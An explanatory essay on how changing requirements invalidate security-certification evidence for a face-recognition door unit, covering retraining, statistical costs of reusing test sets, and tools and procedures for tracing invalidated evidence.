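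**Adding a threat** requires new trials, because the old ones did not test for it. Suppose the original requirement did not cover close relatives of the badge holder. Then an employee's sister joins the cleaning firm, and the data centre wants the door to keep her out. None of the 3,000 strangers tested was related to the badge holder, and testing another 30,000 unrelated strangers would provide no evidence about relatives. For a limit of 1 in 100, the laboratory would need 299 attempts by relatives from 299 different families, with none of them admitted. De la Vara and colleagues describe a similar situation in safety engineering, where an accident in another system reveals a hazard that nobody had considered. The developer then has to analyse the hazard and trace its effects through the requirements, the design and the tests.

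The proof of the lock rules remains valid under all three changes because it does not depend on how well the network tells people apart. The evidence for the old claim about unrelated strangers also remains valid under the third change, which adds another claim to the security case.

### Why learned components are harder

The network stayed the same in these examples, but it may well fail the test with relatives, since sisters often look alike. The developer would then have to change the unit.

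In conventional software, a programmer can often meet a new requirement with a local edit. To make a face-recognition network better at telling sisters apart, however, the developer would add photographs of siblings to the training data and retrain the network. The retrained network may be better at this task and worse at something else, such as recognising people who wear glasses.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes this as the principle that changing anything changes everything. A model mixes all its inputs, so if one changes, training may alter the weight the model gives to all the others. The principle also covers training settings and the choice of data.

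The amount of change varies. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, compared five well-known image classifiers from 2012 onwards. Any two differed on at most 25 per cent of the test pictures in whether their first answer was right. Renggli and colleagues consider that a small difference, and expect successive versions of a single model to differ even less. A 25 per cent difference would be far too large for the door. If retraining changed the decision for only 1 per cent of strangers, always from refusal to acceptance, the unit would let in 10 more strangers per 1,000, ten times the entire limit.

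The reply to the argument therefore still holds for a network, but it saves much less work. Every trial and every attack on the face check lists the weights as a dependency, so retraining flags them all. The argument that changing requirements undermine the evidence is mostly wrong about the controller but nearly right about the network, where a new requirement usually leads to new weights.

The developer can sometimes avoid retraining by meeting the new requirement outside the network. The badge office could ask employees whether they have relatives who work at the site, and the controller could require a PIN from those who do. This is a small change to conventional code and does not affect the network or its trials.

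### The cost of testing again on the same strangers

If the developer does retrain, finding a network that works will probably take several attempts. As long as the camera stays the same, the laboratory can store the pictures from the first trial and run every candidate network on them, so the strangers do not have to come back for each one.

Reusing a test in this way weakens it, because every candidate is another chance to pass by luck. If the developer submits 20 networks that are exactly at the limit and their errors are independent, at least one will pass a trial of 2,995 strangers about 64 per cent of the time. Feedback makes the problem worse, because the developer learns a little about the people in the test from every pass or fail.

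Renggli and colleagues worked out how much larger the test set has to be. They designed a system that automatically tests each new version of a model and reports only "pass" or "fail" to the developer. One team keeps the test data and another builds the models, much like the laboratory and the developer in an evaluation. The system also calculates how many times the first team can use a test set before replacing it.

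Let *H* be the number of candidates and *δ* the acceptable chance that a bad network passes, here 5 per cent. If the developer stops at the first pass, every earlier candidate must have failed. There are therefore only *H* possible networks, namely the first candidate, the one that would follow one fail, the one that would follow two fails, and so on. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, each may have at most a *δ*/*H* chance of passing by luck.

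If the developer continues after a pass and uses every result to decide what to build next, there are many more possibilities. The second network may depend on whether the first passed, so there are two candidates for second place, four for third place and more than half a million for the twentieth. Altogether there are just under 2^*H* possible networks, and each may have a chance of at most *δ*/2^*H*. Renggli and colleagues apply these corrections to accuracy, but they work equally well for a trial that allows no wrong acceptances. The number of strangers is

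*n* ≥ ln(*δ*/*H*) / ln(1 − *p*) or *n* ≥ ln(*δ*/2^*H*) / ln(1 − *p*), with *p* = 0.001.

| How the laboratory uses the test | Strangers needed | Chance that a good network (1 in 5,000) passes |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 2,995 | 55 per cent |
| Up to 20 candidates, stopping at the first pass | 5,989 | 30 per cent |
| 20 candidates, with every pass or fail steering further development | 16,851 | 3 per cent |
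| New strangers for each of 20 candidates | 5,989 each, up to 119,780 in total | 30 per cent |

Going from one candidate to 20 doubles the size of the trial if the developer stops at the first success, and makes it almost six times as large if the developer does not. Both options still need far fewer strangers than recruiting new ones every time. However, the last column shows that almost every network that is five times better than required would fail a trial of 17,000 strangers that allows no errors, so the laboratory would have to design an even larger trial that tolerates a few errors.

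The calculation assumes that the developer learns only one bit per candidate. If a tester mentions that the stranger who got in was an older man with a beard, the developer can add pictures of bearded men to the training data, and the guarantee no longer holds. When a test set has reached its limit, Renggli and colleagues give it to the developer for later development, and the first team collects a new one. In the door example, the strangers would have to agree to this use of their data when they take part.

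Renggli and colleagues also tried their system on eight successive versions of a model that recognises emotions in text messages. The developer had entered them in a competition with 5,509 test messages. Under three different sets of test conditions, the system kept the seventh version and rejected the eighth, which was less accurate on the test. An agile team that always releases its latest version would have shipped the eighth.

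Their system can also require that a new model change at most a given share of the old model's decisions. The door's developer could check this every night on unlabelled pictures. The permitted share would have to be tiny, because the door's total error limit is 0.1 per cent. The condition is better suited to detecting that a new model behaves very differently from the old one than to showing that the new model is safe.

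### Methods for finding evidence that no longer holds

Version numbers show that something on a list has changed, but not whether the evidence is still good enough. To check this, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, tag the parts of a safety argument and express every piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula. After a change, an engineer can query the argument to highlight the evidence that has become invalid. Their example is a camera-based emergency brake for driverless vehicles in a factory.

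In the door's security case, the evidence from the trials could take the form

errors = 0 and *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the limit in the current requirement. With *n* = 3,000, the formula is true for a limit of 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000. When someone enters 1 in 10,000, it becomes false and the query highlights it. A tag such as "trials with people" would then let the developer find all the other evidence that is expensive to renew.

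*The missing link* (2021) presents a method for building safety cases about the perception systems of self-driving cars. The method reduces the number of claims that a change can affect. The structure of the case depends on the task, such as detecting pedestrians, and not on the model that performs it. After retraining, the developer has to measure the error rates again, but the claims and the test sets stay the same, and software can recalculate the higher-level claims. This saves rewriting the case, but for the door the measurements are the expensive part, and the method does not make them cheaper.

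In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) generate parts of the argument automatically. Their example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. It must visit four points in a fixed order, avoid certain areas and stop when its battery runs low. One program checks these properties on a mathematical model of the robot, and a second turns the properties and results into a structured argument. If an engineer changes a property, the second program rewrites the affected part of the argument.

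They also plan a procedure for changes after deployment. It would label every claim valid, invalid or uncertain and estimate the effort needed to renew its evidence, so that engineers can decide what to do first. They have built only the part for the design stage, and engineers still have to link the results of one of the two checking tools by hand. The door's developer could use such a tool for the controller, where a new proof takes minutes after a rule changes. For the trials with strangers, the tool could only mark the claim as invalid.

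*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for safety cases about current AI systems, including a continuous-evolution pattern that covers updates and redeployment. Lee, Zhu and colleagues argue that classical safety cases assume a stable, precisely specified system, whereas developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it. Another company may also update a model the product relies on without telling the product's owner. Their approach links claims to live measurements and updates the case with each round of design or testing. It suits a product whose failures can be observed in use, but the door unit cannot detect its own wrong acceptances, so the central claim about the door would have no live measurement to support it.

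*Evidence-Centric Certification Maintenance for Learning-Enabled Systems Under Continuous Change* is the closest match for a certified product. Lopez-Flores and Muñoz bind each security claim to a fixed set of evidence with version numbers and a recorded origin. A graph connects requirements, controls, tests and results. A written policy defines which changes are material, and a material change triggers new tests only for the affected part. Software helps organise the evidence and spot inconsistencies, while people make the decisions. They piloted the method on a small networked device without a trained model, and the extension to learned components is still a proposal.

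All these methods look for evidence that no longer fits a recorded claim. None of them would have found the problem with the employee's sister, because there was no claim about relatives to check evidence against. Somebody has to notice the new threat and write it down before any tool can help.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, suggests two measures that a laboratory could use to judge whether a developer's records work. Evidence linkage measures whether claims connect to evidence that somebody can inspect. Invalidation latency measures how quickly people withdraw conclusions after an assumption behind them fails. Dykstra wrote about AI agents that change software on their own, but the measures are easy to apply to the door. An evaluator could alter one item in a copy of the project, such as the version of the image preparation code, and time how long the developer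 takes to identify all the affected evidence.

### How companies manage security evidence in practice

In practice, the reply to the argument depends on whether companies keep good records. Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at six European companies that make or support vehicles and medical devices.

The companies knew that security evidence mattered but were not yet good at managing it. In large companies, practices varied between teams because they worked with different technologies and had different levels of security expertise. Four of the six companies were still setting up common processes and templates. An interviewee at a medical supplier said that people often used the same term but understood it completely differently.

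All six considered traceability (the links from requirements to code, tests and evidence) important but practised it to varying degrees. Responsibility for the evidence was also scattered. Developers mostly created and maintained it, while product owners, risk owners, security officers, auditors and lawyers each had some part in owning, collecting or supervising it.

One of the medical companies described how it handled change in an agile process. If a change affects a risk, the team updates the risk analysis, and the developers build any new countermeasure in a coming sprint. This is a sensible way to keep the product up to date with the risks, but it does not by itself identify the old evidence that the change has invalidated. Finding that evidence requires the links that the companies maintained unevenly.

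Mohamad concludes in the thesis that companies handle security evidence mainly within teams, without a company-wide framework, and that the obstacles are more organisational than technical. If that is right, buying one of the tracing tools will not help much until somebody is responsible for keeping the links up to date.

Six companies are a small sample, and the researchers found them through their own contacts. Many other companies replied that security assurance was on their agenda but that nobody was working on it yet, so the six may be ahead of the average. None of this evidence is specific to Common Criteria evaluations, where a laboratory checks the records. But the laboratory sees the records only when the developer submits them, and the critic's third step can easily happen between submissions.

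### A procedure for one iteration

If the whole unit is inside the evaluation boundary, the following steps would let the door's developer change a requirement without leaving outdated evidence in the security case.

1. **Write the new claim first.** The developer gives it a new version number and states its limit, its test population and the attacks it covers. Someone who knows the site asks whether the change brings in a threat that no existing claim mentions.
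2. **Compare it with the old claim.** If the old claim implies the new one, the evidence carries over. If the new claim is a stricter limit on the same quantity, the old trials count towards a larger total. If it concerns people or attacks that the laboratory never tested, the developer plans new trials.
3. **Choose where to meet it.** The developer looks for a solution in the controller or in the procedures at the site before deciding to retrain the network.
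4. **List the affected evidence.** The developer searches the dependency lists, including indirect dependencies, and marks each piece as valid, insufficient or invalid. A second person checks a sample of the pieces marked valid, because a missing entry in a list would leave stale evidence there.
5. **Develop on separate data.** If retraining is necessary, the developer compares candidates on its own pictures, as often as it likes, and keeps away from the laboratory's test set.
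6. **Agree on the test budget.** Before the first candidate goes to the laboratory, the two sides fix the maximum number of candidates, what the laboratory will report about each, and the number of strangers that follows from this. Stopping at the first pass is much the cheapest rule.
7. **Renew the cheap evidence in every sprint and the expensive evidence once.** Software tests and the proof of the lock rules can run every night. The trials with people and the attacks by experts should wait until the data centre has confirmed that it will not change the requirements again before release.
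8. **Update the security case before closing the task.** The developer connects each claim to its current evidence and moves the invalid pieces to an archive, where they remain available as a record of earlier versions.
9. **Submit the change.** For a product that already has a certificate, the list from step 4 becomes the core of the impact analysis, and the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. Until it has decided, the developer labels the new version as uncertified.
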